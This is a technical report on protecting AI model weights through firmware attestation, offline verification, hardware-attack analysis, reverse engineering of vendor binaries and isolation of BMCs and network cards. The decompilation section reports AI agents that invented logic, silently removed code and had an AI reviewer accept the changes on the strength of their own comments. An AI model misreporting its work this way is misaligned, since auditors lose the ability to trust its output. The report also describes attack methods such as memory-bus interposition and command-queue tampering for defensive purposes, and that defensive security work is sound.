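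Updates can cause false alarms. NVIDIA's BMC package always includes an FPGA image, and installing only the BMC firmware or only the FPGA image may leave measurements that match no manifest. Some components have two copies of their firmware in separate flash chips. The reference values assume that the copies match, but they may differ briefly during an update. A lab should tell its verifier about planned updates so that staff don't learn to ignore the warnings.

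NVIDIA's manifests do not cover everything in the server. Some other companies with firmware in a DGX B200 support SPDM on some products, but the lab has to ask each one for reference values. If the lab bought the server from Dell or Cisco, it needs that company's values for the BMC and boot firmware.

Control SI-7(9) in the SL5 draft requires AI accelerators to verify their boot process using a hardware root of trust, and to store measurements so that another machine can confirm they started with authorised firmware. For other components, Thiergart and colleagues defer to existing government rules, which call for boot verification only on components that support it. A network card without that support could therefore comply. That is strange, because the card can often read the weights and is built to send data out. Labs should only buy network cards that provide signed SPDM measurements.

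### Verifying reports in an air-gapped cluster

The SL5 draft requires a network with no external connections, but NVIDIA's usual verification methods depend on its online services. The remote method sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local verifier runs on the customer's machine but still fetches manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends the local method for air-gapped systems and says it has "zero network dependencies after initial setup", but its comparison table rates the method's network dependency as medium.

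A lab can supply the missing data itself:

1. On a connected machine outside the cluster, staff download the reference manifests for the releases the lab has approved and check NVIDIA's signatures.
2. They download signed responses from NVIDIA's revocation service for the certificates in use. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives a command that saves such a response to a file.
3. They carry the files into the cluster on physical media, after the usual security checks.
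4. The verifier reads the manifests from a local folder, an option described in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, and gets the revocation responses from a server inside the cluster.
5. It sends a fresh nonce to each GPU and checks the report as usual.

Revocation is the hardest part to check offline. The online service normally repeats a second nonce, separate from the GPU's, to prove that its response is new, which a stored response can't do. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* lets customers switch off this nonce check but warns that an attacker could then replay an old response. If the lab imports new data every 30 days and NVIDIA revokes a stolen key the day after an import, the cluster may accept that key for another 29 days. The lab must never switch off the GPU's own nonce, which works without an internet connection.

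Caching these responses is a recognised practice. The IETF's *RFC 9919*, from February 2026, describes how certificate authorities can prepare revocation responses in advance and clients can store them. But every GPU has its own certificate, so a lab with 20,000 GPUs needs at least 20,000 responses each time. NVIDIA may also learn from the requests exactly which GPUs are in the secret cluster.

The lab could instead take the GPUs' reports out of the cluster and verify them elsewhere. NVIDIA's command-line tool can save a report to a file and check it later, as long as the user supplies the original nonce. This is adequate for an occasional audit but too slow for deciding whether a server may receive weights, and each outgoing file gives an attacker another possible way to smuggle data out.

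NVIDIA also has a product for this situation called Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The download described in NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* includes source code, so a lab may be able to audit this part of the system. Staff in an air-gapped cluster must still bring in new data regularly.

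Offline verification can also help labs with internet access. Intel warns that its combined CPU and GPU verification service returns an error when NVIDIA's service is unavailable. If a lab releases weights only to servers that pass verification, an NVIDIA outage could stop it from starting new servers.

### What a match proves

If every check passes, the lab knows that a genuine NVIDIA device reports the firmware NVIDIA published for that version, but not whether that firmware is safe. NVIDIA writes the code, signs it and publishes the reference values, so if an attacker compromises NVIDIA's build system to insert a backdoor, the malicious release will still match those values. Likewise, if SolarWinds had published a hash of each update, its compromised updates would have matched their hashes.

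The measurements also describe how the device started, so they may not change if an attacker exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running. Thiergart and colleagues want continuous verification with logs that reveal tampering. Repeated checks can detect a device that someone has replaced or restarted with different firmware, but they may miss malicious code that exists only in memory. This gap matters in training clusters, where a server might run for weeks between restarts.

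Measurement helps when a thief has stolen the vendor's firmware signing key. The thief can sign malicious firmware that the GPU will load, but its hash won't appear in NVIDIA's manifests unless the thief can also sign manifests. The thief also can't easily pass the malicious firmware off as the genuine release, because the GPU derives its attestation key partly from the firmware's measurements. Altered early firmware gets a different key, and the matching certificate identifies the altered code. Both protections depend on the fixed code in the chip taking the first measurement correctly.

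### Keeping a list of approved hashes

NVIDIA's standard comparison can accept old firmware. The verifier reads the firmware version from the GPU's report, then fetches the manifest for that version. If an attacker has installed an old release with a known flaw, the verifier compares it with that release's manifest, and the check passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate. In April 2025, the public index that the IETF page reproduces still included GPU driver 535.104.05, from 2023.

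A lab can block old firmware versions that still have valid signatures and manifests by keeping its own list of approved hashes and rejecting everything else. The lab adds a release only after its staff have tested it or an outside laboratory has reviewed it, and removes it when someone finds a serious flaw.

If the vendor publishes no reference value for a measurement, the lab can measure several new machines, preferably from different deliveries, and add the results to the list. If all the machines arrived with the same malicious firmware, the lab will approve it by mistake, but it will still notice later changes. Labs could also compare lists to detect a firmware version made for only one of them.

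The list should also include device identities. NVIDIA's results include a unique identifier for each GPU, and CPU reports can also identify the processor. A lab that accepts only the devices it has bought can reject a genuine GPU or CPU that belongs to someone else.

NVIDIA argues for keeping reference values outside the customer's infrastructure, where an intruder in the customer's network cannot reach them. An attacker who can edit the lab's own list can indeed approve malicious firmware. To reduce this risk, the lab can require two people to sign every change with keys they keep offline. It can also require a device to match both NVIDIA's manifest and the lab's list, so that an attacker has to compromise both.

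The extra work is moderate. A new driver release means new hashes for the GPU firmware and the server's disk image. The lab has to accept both the old and new hashes while it updates its machines, then remember to delete the old ones. NVIDIA's verification tool already accepts rules written by the customer, and Trustee, an open-source verification system that NVIDIA documents, includes a service for storing reference values.

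### Attacks on hardware attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas such as confidential virtual machines. They placed a device between the processor and a DDR5 memory module, the type used in current servers, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000.

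The researchers extracted secret keys from protected software on both Intel and AMD processors. On fully updated Intel machines, these included keys that sign hardware attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running inside a protected virtual machine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's virtual machine as its trust anchor, so a false CPU report undermines the GPU's genuine one. Without needing to break the GPU, they ran unprotected workloads on it and still passed NVIDIA's checks.

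AMD confirms the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but announces no fix, because it doesn't intend SEV-SNP to stop physical attacks. Intel doesn't plan a fix either, according to SC Media.

Other recent attacks needed different kinds of access, and the vendors fixed some of them:

| Attack | Access needed | Technology affected | Vendor response |
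|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Usually brief physical access to a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued firmware updates |
| EntrySign, 2025 | Administrator access to the server | AMD processors, including SEV-SNP | AMD issued updates |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, an older form of protection | Outside Intel's threat model |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Outside both companies' threat models |
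| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access to DDR5 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | No fix planned |

When a vendor issues a fix, the verifier has to require it. CPU attestation reports include the version of the processor's security firmware, so a lab can reject machines without the update.

A lab that owns its data centre can keep most people away from the memory slots, but a bribed technician could still reach them, or someone could alter a server before delivery. A lab that rents servers also has to trust the cloud provider's guards and staff.

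Guards don't protect against an attacker who buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses that key to impersonate a machine in the lab's cluster. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor could accept the attacker's report. If the verifier rejects reports from all processors except the lab's own, the attacker would need a key from one of the lab's servers.

The vendors' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for many customers, but not for a lab defending against the SL5 threat model, which includes physical intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues identify the exclusion as a gap in current commercial accelerators and call for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted.

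## Testing and reverse engineering the binaries

A matching hash identifies the binary a server is running but doesn't show what the binary does. Without source code, a lab has to test or reverse engineer the binary to find out. This work was slow and specialised until 2026, when AI agents made much of it far cheaper.

### Examining a binary without its source

The easiest first step is often to compare a new release with the previous one. Tools such as BinDiff match the functions in two binaries and list those that changed. An engineer can then ask the vendor about any change not explained in the release notes.

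Comparing releases of SolarWinds' Orion software might have exposed the attack on the company, because a customer could have noticed new code that contacted an outside server. The malicious code was about 4,000 lines long and was in a .NET component, which is easy to turn back into readable source. The security company FireEye found it by reverse engineering the update, but only after noticing intruders in its own network. Comparing releases doesn't help if the first one was already malicious, and a change of compiler can hide the important differences by altering almost every function.

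A disassembler turns machine code into a readable list of instructions, and a decompiler such as the NSA's free tool Ghidra turns those instructions into rough C code. An engineer can search the result for hard-coded passwords, undocumented commands and leftover debugging functions.

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It suits cuBLAS, which runs inside an ordinary program. GSP firmware is harder to fuzz. Modern fuzzers choose their next input based on which code the earlier inputs ran, but the lab can only send the firmware commands and see its replies. Running the firmware in an emulator would show which code ran, but someone would first have to imitate the GPU's undocumented hardware in software.

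Fuzzing finds accidental flaws much more readily than backdoors. If a backdoor opens only when a command contains one particular 64-bit number, a fuzzer that tries a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Disassembly is more likely to find the backdoor, because the binary has to contain code that checks the command for that number.

A lab can also record the system calls a library makes and the traffic a device sends. cuBLAS doesn't need to open a network connection, so even one attempt would be alarming. But malicious code can stay inactive during a test, and a network card could hide stolen data in traffic that looks normal.

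### What encryption and licences prevent

Vendors encrypt some firmware as well as signing it, and only the chip has the key. Intel does this with the microcode updates for its processors. A lab can compare the hash of an encrypted file with other customers' copies and test the device that runs it, but can't disassemble the file. Encryption can still fail against a determined attacker, as it did in 2020 when researchers extracted the microcode key from some of Intel's low-power processors. The main GSP firmware is readable, so the obstacle to disassembling it is legal.

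NVIDIA's 2026 licence for CUDA and the driver forbids reverse engineering, as do its terms for server GPU firmware. Disassembling cuBLAS would breach that ban whether a person or an AI agent did it. So would comparing two releases function by function, because the tools start by disassembling both. Checking a library's results or recording its traffic is probably allowed, since neither involves disassembling it. The ban on bypassing security mechanisms might cover attempts to load altered firmware, which is one of the most useful tests a buyer can run.

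Some countries' laws override some of these terms. EU law lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study and test it while running it, and a contract cannot remove that right. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, though the contract can set conditions. It is less clear that the ruling covers searching for errors nobody has noticed yet.

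American law is less helpful. A copyright exemption lets researchers bypass technical protections for good-faith security work, but it doesn't override a contract. In 2003 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, so the vendor's written permission is especially valuable to an American lab.

### The IBM and Ohio State experiments

Gu and colleagues learned a lot about the H100's confidential computing mode, mostly by working around the closed code. They logged what the open drivers did, read NVIDIA's patents, and replaced OpenSSL, an open encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that recorded each request.

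Gu and colleagues gave one H100 to a confidential virtual machine and tried two versions of the driver and CUDA. They assumed that the attacker controls the rest of the server, as a dishonest cloud administrator might. The CPU and GPU have to exchange data through memory that this attacker can read and change, so everything important needs encryption or a signature. They counted 44 keys that the driver and GPU set up for this purpose.

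**The register scan.** Software controls a GPU by reading and writing numbered locations called registers. In protected mode, a firewall should hide most of them from the host. The firewall matters because the H100 relies on access controls rather than encryption to protect its own memory while computing, as an earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explained.

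The researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. In protected mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value.

The firewall hides nearly all the registers, but 1,042 remain visible. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 were harmless. They asked NVIDIA to explain why those registers need to stay visible. The scan only read the registers, so it didn't test whether an attacker could still write to the hidden ones.

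**The data paths.** The researchers identified six routes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for anything exposed on each.

| Data path | What it carries | What an attacker on the host might see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Unencrypted queue information, including which command is next |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data the driver reads or writes | The rough size of a transfer, from how long it takes |
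| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory access | When a new fault arrives |
| Unified memory | Operations that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders, which are signed but readable, and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, other user data and GPU programs | Unknown |

The clearest problem was in the first path, where the driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the information about the queue. Without decrypting any commands, an attacker could change the markers that show which one comes next, and so might make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder them.

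The queue is also easy to find. The driver keeps a table of the queue's memory addresses, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. An attacker can scan memory one page at a time for a page that begins with its own address.

The other leaks look less serious. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an attacker could guess a transfer's size. An attacker could also try to point SEC2 at a list of malicious commands, but SEC2 checks each command's signature and should reject them. The completion signals for memory wiping have no such protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. A forged signal might make the driver treat memory as wiped before the wipe has finished.

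None of these leaks directly exposes the model weights. But the weights travel over the CUDA path, the only path Gu and colleagues could not rate. They wrote a small test program and saw which keys CUDA requested, but the closed runtime and user-mode driver do the rest without involving the open driver, so the team could only describe what NVIDIA ought to encrypt.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper includes no reply from the company. They noticed that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory wiping, while older ones reused a key from another task. One of the new keys is for encryption, but nothing uses it yet, so they speculate that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the wiping commands.

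These results may not apply to a whole server, because the tests used one GPU at a time. In NVIDIA's later multi-GPU mode, traffic between H100s is unencrypted for the sake of speed, and NVIDIA was expected to start encrypting this traffic with Blackwell. The study looked for design flaws in a system working as NVIDIA intended. It would probably have missed a secret command in the GSP firmware, because the researchers could log only the commands that the driver sent.

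### Checking a math library's results

A lab can check some closed code by checking its answers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to verify a matrix multiplication. Suppose cuBLAS multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and columns, and returns *C*. The lab picks a list *x* of *n* random zeros and ones and checks whether

*A*(*Bx*) = *Cx*

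This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, each of which needs about 2*n*² operations. Multiplying the matrices again would need about 2*n*³. For *n* = 8,192:

check: 6 × 8,192² ≈ 4.0 × 10⁸ operations

full product: 2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² operations

The check therefore needs about 2,700 times less arithmetic.

If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If *C* is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. For example, suppose the correct product is

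| | |
|---|---|
| 19 | 22 |
| 43 | 50 |

and the library returns 51 in place of 50. If the second number in *x* is 1, the wrong entry counts towards *Cx* and the check fails, as it should. If the second number is 0, the wrong entry drops out and the check passes. Several wrong entries can sometimes cancel out, but never for more than half of the possible lists. This is because, once every other number in *x* is fixed, at most one of the two choices for the number that multiplies a given wrong entry can make the errors in its row add up to zero.

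With *k* independent lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty lists bring it below one in a million and require less than 1% of the arithmetic of the full product.

The saving in time is smaller, because the GPU has to read all three matrices from memory. In a 16-bit format they take up about 400 megabytes, which an H100 can read in about 0.12 milliseconds. The full product takes a little over a millisecond at the chip's top speed, so checking it adds roughly a tenth to the time. Using twenty lists takes little longer than using one if the GPU handles them together. A lab that checked one multiplication in 100 would spend about 0.1% of its computing time on the checks.

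Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when the library works perfectly. The lab has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide small changes among them. The common bfloat16 format rounds each entry of *C* by up to about 0.4%. Each number in *Cx* is the sum of about 4,096 entries, and their combined rounding error is typically around a tenth of the size of one ordinary entry, so the test would probably miss a 5% change to a single entry.

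A lab can avoid rounding by testing with small whole numbers. If every entry of *A* and *B* is −1, 0 or 1, no entry of *C* can be larger than 8,192, so a 32-bit result stores every entry exactly. Any difference is then a real error, provided the lab does the check in high enough precision. A malicious library could detect such unusual matrices and return correct results only for them, so the lab should check some real workloads too. It should also write the checking routine itself, since a check that used cuBLAS would rely on the library being tested.

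Freivalds' test is good at catching ordinary bugs and crude sabotage, but it can't detect a library that multiplies correctly while copying the weights somewhere else. Spot checks will also usually miss sabotage with a rare trigger. If the library gives one wrong answer in a billion and the lab checks 1% of its multiplications, the lab has only a 1% chance of checking any given wrong answer.

### Testing boards before acceptance

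Control SR-5(2) in the SL5 draft requires a lab to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want the tests to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that hardware attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

To test whether a device refuses modified firmware, testers should alter every part of the image, including its tables and version numbers. They should also try old releases with valid signatures. Changing only one byte could miss flaws like the one in Supermicro's BMC check, which might well have passed that test because the attack also required changing the table that listed which parts of the image to hash.

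The draft doesn't say how many boards to test. Suppose someone has altered a fraction *p* of the boards in a large delivery, and the lab picks *m* of them at random. The chance of picking at least one altered board is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If 1% of boards are altered, the lab needs 299 samples for a 95% chance, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Share of boards altered | Samples for a 95% chance of including one |
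|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the test detects every altered board. If it detects only half of them, the lab needs 598 samples in the 1% case. An extra chip soldered to a board might show up only on an X-ray, one of the methods in the government guidance that the SL5 draft reproduces.

Sampling works best against widespread problems, such as counterfeits that a reseller has mixed into a shipment. But a spy who wants the weights may need only one altered board in the right server. If one board in 20,000 is altered, a sample of 299 has about a 1.5% chance of including it. A lab could run automated tests on every board and save the slow physical inspections for a sample. It should choose that sample itself, because a supplier who knows which boards the lab will inspect can make sure they are clean.

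A malicious release with a valid signature is a different problem because it reaches every board. The first board the lab tests will have it, and if the test can't recognise it, testing 298 more adds nothing. The lab would do better to spend the same effort examining one copy of the firmware thoroughly. SR-5(2) also covers updates, so the lab would have to repeat this work for every release it installs.

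### AI agents that rebuild source code

In October 2026, a website where hobbyists rebuilt the source code of video games announced it was closing because AI had made the work too easy. Its administrator said rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Recent models had made the process much faster, with some human guidance and review.

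Many of these projects aim for a "matching" decompilation, which is source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because they can check each attempt automatically and keep trying for hours. It also notes that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that agents have now finished.

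Agents can do similar work on commercial software. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor from the Turla hacking group. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the problems in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark built from private programs, on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools are also easy to get. *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a free project that connects coding agents to Ghidra and similar programs.

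A matching decompilation would be very valuable to a lab that can't get the vendor's source. The rebuilt code compiles to the vendor's exact binary, so the lab would know that the code it reviews matches that binary, which most source reviews don't establish. The names and comments would still be the agent's guesses, so a reviewer couldn't rely on them.

Decompiled code that doesn't exactly match the original can be badly misleading. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes using agents to decompile a first-person shooter. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of it, and the game started and loaded maps. But Heumann found that the readable code was "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some logic and removed logic they considered unnecessary. An AI reviewer had accepted many of these changes because the other agents had justified them in comments. Heumann concluded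 that the project needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original.

Removing logic is the worst of these mistakes for a security audit. A backdoor can look like unnecessary code, so an agent might remove it, and the auditor would not see it in the rebuilt source. Unless that source compiles to a byte-for-byte match of the original binary, an auditor should use it as a guide to the machine code and confirm anything important in the binary.

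### How far this carries over to firmware

Agents should be able to read a lot of unencrypted firmware, but proving they have rebuilt it correctly will be harder. A byte-for-byte match normally requires the original compiler and settings, which a firmware vendor may never have released. Without them, an agent can run the original and rebuilt functions on the same inputs and compare the results. *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) describes a system that does this with fuzzing and needs no existing tests. But many firmware functions read and write hardware registers, so the test also has to simulate the hardware's responses.

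*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared published AI decompilation methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions in many ways. The best method produced working equivalents for 41% of samples that used Thumb2, an instruction set common in small microcontrollers. Results were better on most other processor types, including RISC-V, which NVIDIA uses for the FSP, GSP and SEC2. They were worse on heavily optimised code, which is what vendors usually release.

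The original programming language also made a big difference. In a smaller test, an open model with 31 billion parameters recovered working C from 59% of programs written in C, but from 13% of those written in Ada and 10% of those in Rust. This could be a problem for labs, because NVIDIA has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language based on Ada, and Caliptra's firmware is in Rust.

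These percentages probably understate what the best current models can do. Kohli and colleagues found that larger models did better, and the 31-billion-parameter model is far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. But they tested single functions, and real firmware has thousands that depend on each other. Among successful reverse-engineering projects, the closest to GPU firmware is Nvdriver, the kernel driver, but it runs on the server's CPU, where its developer could test each change.

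Even if a lab perfectly reconstructed the GSP firmware, the GPU would not run the lab's own build. The lab could still audit the code and report flaws to NVIDIA, if the licence allowed it.

Attackers can use the same tools and don't need the vendor's permission. When a vendor releases a security fix, an agent can compare the new firmware with the old and work out what was wrong, which gives the attacker a way into every machine that hasn't been updated. Testing each release for months before installing it is therefore riskier than it used to be. A lab should do this comparison itself where it has permission, and install a release early if it fixes a flaw that an attacker could reach.

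## Limiting what an untrusted component can reach

Testing can find a flaw or a backdoor in a vendor binary, but it can't prove that none remains. A lab should therefore also assume that one of its vendor binaries is hostile or flawed, work out what that binary could still do, and remove as much of its access as is practical. One of the main tools for this is the IOMMU, a unit in the server's CPU that restricts which memory a device can read or write.

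| Component | What a hostile one could do | Main limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Restart, reflash or disable its server, and attack other BMCs | Separate management network | Extra switches and cables, slower work for administrators |
| NIC | Copy or alter whatever it carries, and read server memory | IOMMU, and encryption before data reaches the card | Low for loading weights, very high for training |
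| GPU firmware | Read the weights and corrupt results | IOMMU, and a cap on data leaving the cluster | All outputs must fit through a slow link |
| Math libraries | Anything the program that loads them can do | No network access for that program | Engineering time, and often impractical across several servers |

### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

AMI's MegaRAC software runs on baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in servers from many makers. In late 2024 the firmware security company Eclypsium found a way to bypass its login while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw, according to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). Some of AMI's source code had leaked online, and Eclypsium said the leak had made much of its earlier research possible. Attackers could also have read the leaked code, which most owners of the servers had never seen.

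An operating system can send commands to its server's BMC over an internal connection, and the BMC may accept them without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that MegaRAC checked whether a command had come from the server by reading an address in the command. An attacker elsewhere on the network could forge that address and create an administrator account.

AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) gives the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* warns that an attacker could install malware, alter firmware, damage the hardware or keep the server rebooting indefinitely. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on machines including the Cray XD670, which HPE sells for AI training with eight H100 or H200 GPUs.

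AMI released its fix only to server makers, on 11 March 2025. Each maker then had to add it to its own firmware and send that to customers (SecurityWeek, *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*). Eclypsium published the technical details a week after AMI's release, when most customers still had nothing to install. HPE updated the Cray XD670 on 20 March. Network World dates Lenovo's fix to 17 April, although SecurityWeek saw a Lenovo advisory in March. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), which lists the fixed versions for its servers, is dated 25 April.

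NetApp (2025), which uses MegaRAC in some storage products, decided in May that two product lines would never get a fix. It released a fix for a third line on 30 July, 141 days after AMI released its own.

By then attackers were using the flaw. CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, without naming the attackers or their victims. Eclypsium notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. US civilian agencies had until 16 July to protect affected products or stop using them, according to NIST's vulnerability database. NetApp released its last fix two weeks after that deadline.

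Customers also had trouble finding out whether they were affected. SecurityWeek listed Dell among the companies whose devices contain AMI's BMC software, but Dell told customers that its servers use its own controller and were safe. Network World listed Supermicro as a MegaRAC user, but Fischer, writing for a company that sells Supermicro-based servers, says in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* that those systems were unaffected. A lab with a good inventory could have checked its own machines.

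While they waited, customers could cut off network access to the BMC. NetApp told them to unplug its network port or put it behind a firewall that admitted only trusted users. Eclypsium also suggested watching the logs for new accounts, and checking new servers before use because they almost always arrive with old firmware. Unplugging the port is free, but someone then has to walk to the server whenever it hangs. Unplugging also leaves the internal connection in place, so an attacker who already controlled the operating system could still exploit the flaw.

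### Separate management networks

A lab that had already isolated its BMCs would have had much less to do in March 2025. A good management network has four parts:

1. Each BMC connects through its own port to switches that carry no other traffic.
2. The switches stop BMCs from communicating with each other. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could otherwise use one BMC to send malicious commands to every other BMC on the same network segment.
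3. Administrators reach the BMCs only through a few well-protected machines that require multi-factor authentication.
4. A firewall blocks any connection that a BMC tries to open, apart from a short list such as the lab's log server.

The equipment is cheap. If a 48-port switch costs $5,000, the lab pays about $100 per server, and each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bigger drawback is inconvenience, because engineers have to go through the protected machines even when a cluster fails in the middle of the night.

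Many organisations don't take even the first step of keeping server management interfaces off the internet. Eclypsium found about 1,000 MegaRAC interfaces exposed in 2025. A wider search by the security company runZero found 86,000 exposed baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of various makes (TechRadar, August 2026, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). More than 36,000 exposed BMCs still had a 13-year-old flaw (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). BMCs with open-source firmware also need isolation, because runZero found critical flaws in OpenBMC implementations too (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

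Some BMCs switch to the server's main network port if their own port has no cable. Unplugging the management cable may therefore move the BMC onto a more exposed network, so the lab should turn this feature off first.

Isolating a BMC from the internet makes an attack less likely but doesn't limit the harm if one succeeds. Eclypsium's severity score for the AMI flaw falls only from 10.0 to 9.4 when the BMC is off the internet, because an attacker who gets onto the management network can still do nearly everything. Attackers can also get in through the equipment on that network. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, 2026) describes a flaw in Opengear console servers, which administrators use to reach equipment when the normal network is down. The flaw let an attacker without a password take over the console server and then access every device wired to it.

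A management network also can't limit what a BMC does to its own server. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a flaw in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the GPU tray's controller. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.6.0. The Supermicro flaws sometimes let a BMC administrator install altered firmware that would survive a reinstall. Encrypted disks and a key server that requires hardware attestation can keep the weights from a server that a BMC has restarted with the wrong software.

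### Memory limits for network cards and GPUs

A NIC or GPU can read and write the server's memory without the CPU copying the data. If nothing restricts this access, a hostile card can search all the memory for weights and passwords.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which memory a device can reach by checking each request against a table that the operating system maintains. Suppose a program sends 8 kilobytes over the network from a server whose memory is divided into 4-kilobyte pages. The operating system gives the network card permission to read the two pages that hold the data, and removes it after the transfer. If the card tries to read a third page, the IOMMU blocks the request and can report it.

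The protection depends on the settings. Linux can delay removing permissions to save time, which lets the card keep reading old pages for a short period. Address Translation Services lets a device look up addresses in advance and mark its later requests as already checked. A hostile card could mark any request that way, so a lab should disable the feature for cards it doesn't trust. Permission also covers whole pages, so the card can read anything else stored on them.

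Overheads vary with how a program uses memory. In 2018 Neugebauer and colleagues found that the IOMMU cut the speed of 64-byte reads by almost 70% when a device used many different pages, but had no measurable effect on reads of 512 bytes or more. AI servers mostly move large blocks, so the overhead of protecting ordinary server memory should be small.

Direct transfers between GPUs and NICs are harder to restrict. In a typical training server, the NIC reads the GPU's memory through a PCIe switch, so the data doesn't pass through the IOMMU in the CPU. The lab can configure the switch to send these requests up to the CPU for checking, but they then take a longer and busier route. NVIDIA warns NCCL users that this redirection can greatly reduce performance or even make a program hang, and suggests turning it off on servers that don't use virtual machines. A lab that follows this advice keeps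 training fast, but the NIC may be able to read GPU memory without any check by the IOMMU.

The IOMMU can protect the rest of the server from GPU firmware, but it can't protect the weights on that GPU, because the GSP has to be able to access them. The lab can only make it hard for the GSP to pass the weights on, by giving the GPU access to as little server memory as possible. It also has to assume that the GPU could still send data to any NIC it exchanges data with. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to control their own memory isolation, which instead protects the GPU's data from a compromised server.

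### Encryption before data reaches the network card

If the CPU or GPU encrypts data before sending it to the NIC, a malicious NIC can copy only ciphertext. It can still record when data moves, how much moves and where it goes.

Many NICs can encrypt traffic themselves, which is fast and protects the data as it passes through cables and switches. But the card receives the data unencrypted, so this does not protect the data from the card itself. A lab that sees "encrypted network traffic" in a product description needs to check which chip does the encrypting.

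The cost of encrypting on the CPU depends on how much data has to move. In 2023 NVIDIA measured about 4 gigabytes a second for encrypted transfers between a CPU and an H100, limited by the CPU's encryption speed. The unencrypted link can carry about 60. At 4 gigabytes a second, a server needs

2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 seconds

to load 2 terabytes of weights, or a little over eight minutes. This is tolerable if the server then runs the model for days. Once the weights are loaded, little else has to cross the link. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured slowdowns of less than 7% in 2024 for most language-model requests on one H100.

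Training is much more demanding. A DGX B200 has eight cluster network ports that each carry 400 gigabits a second, so together they can send 400 gigabytes a second and receive as much again. If one CPU core can encrypt or decrypt 5 gigabytes a second, the server needs

(400 + 400) ÷ 5 = 160 cores

for encryption alone, and it has 112. The data would also have to take a detour through the CPU's memory, which direct transfers exist to avoid. The GPU could do the encryption, but its general-purpose cores would then have less time for training.

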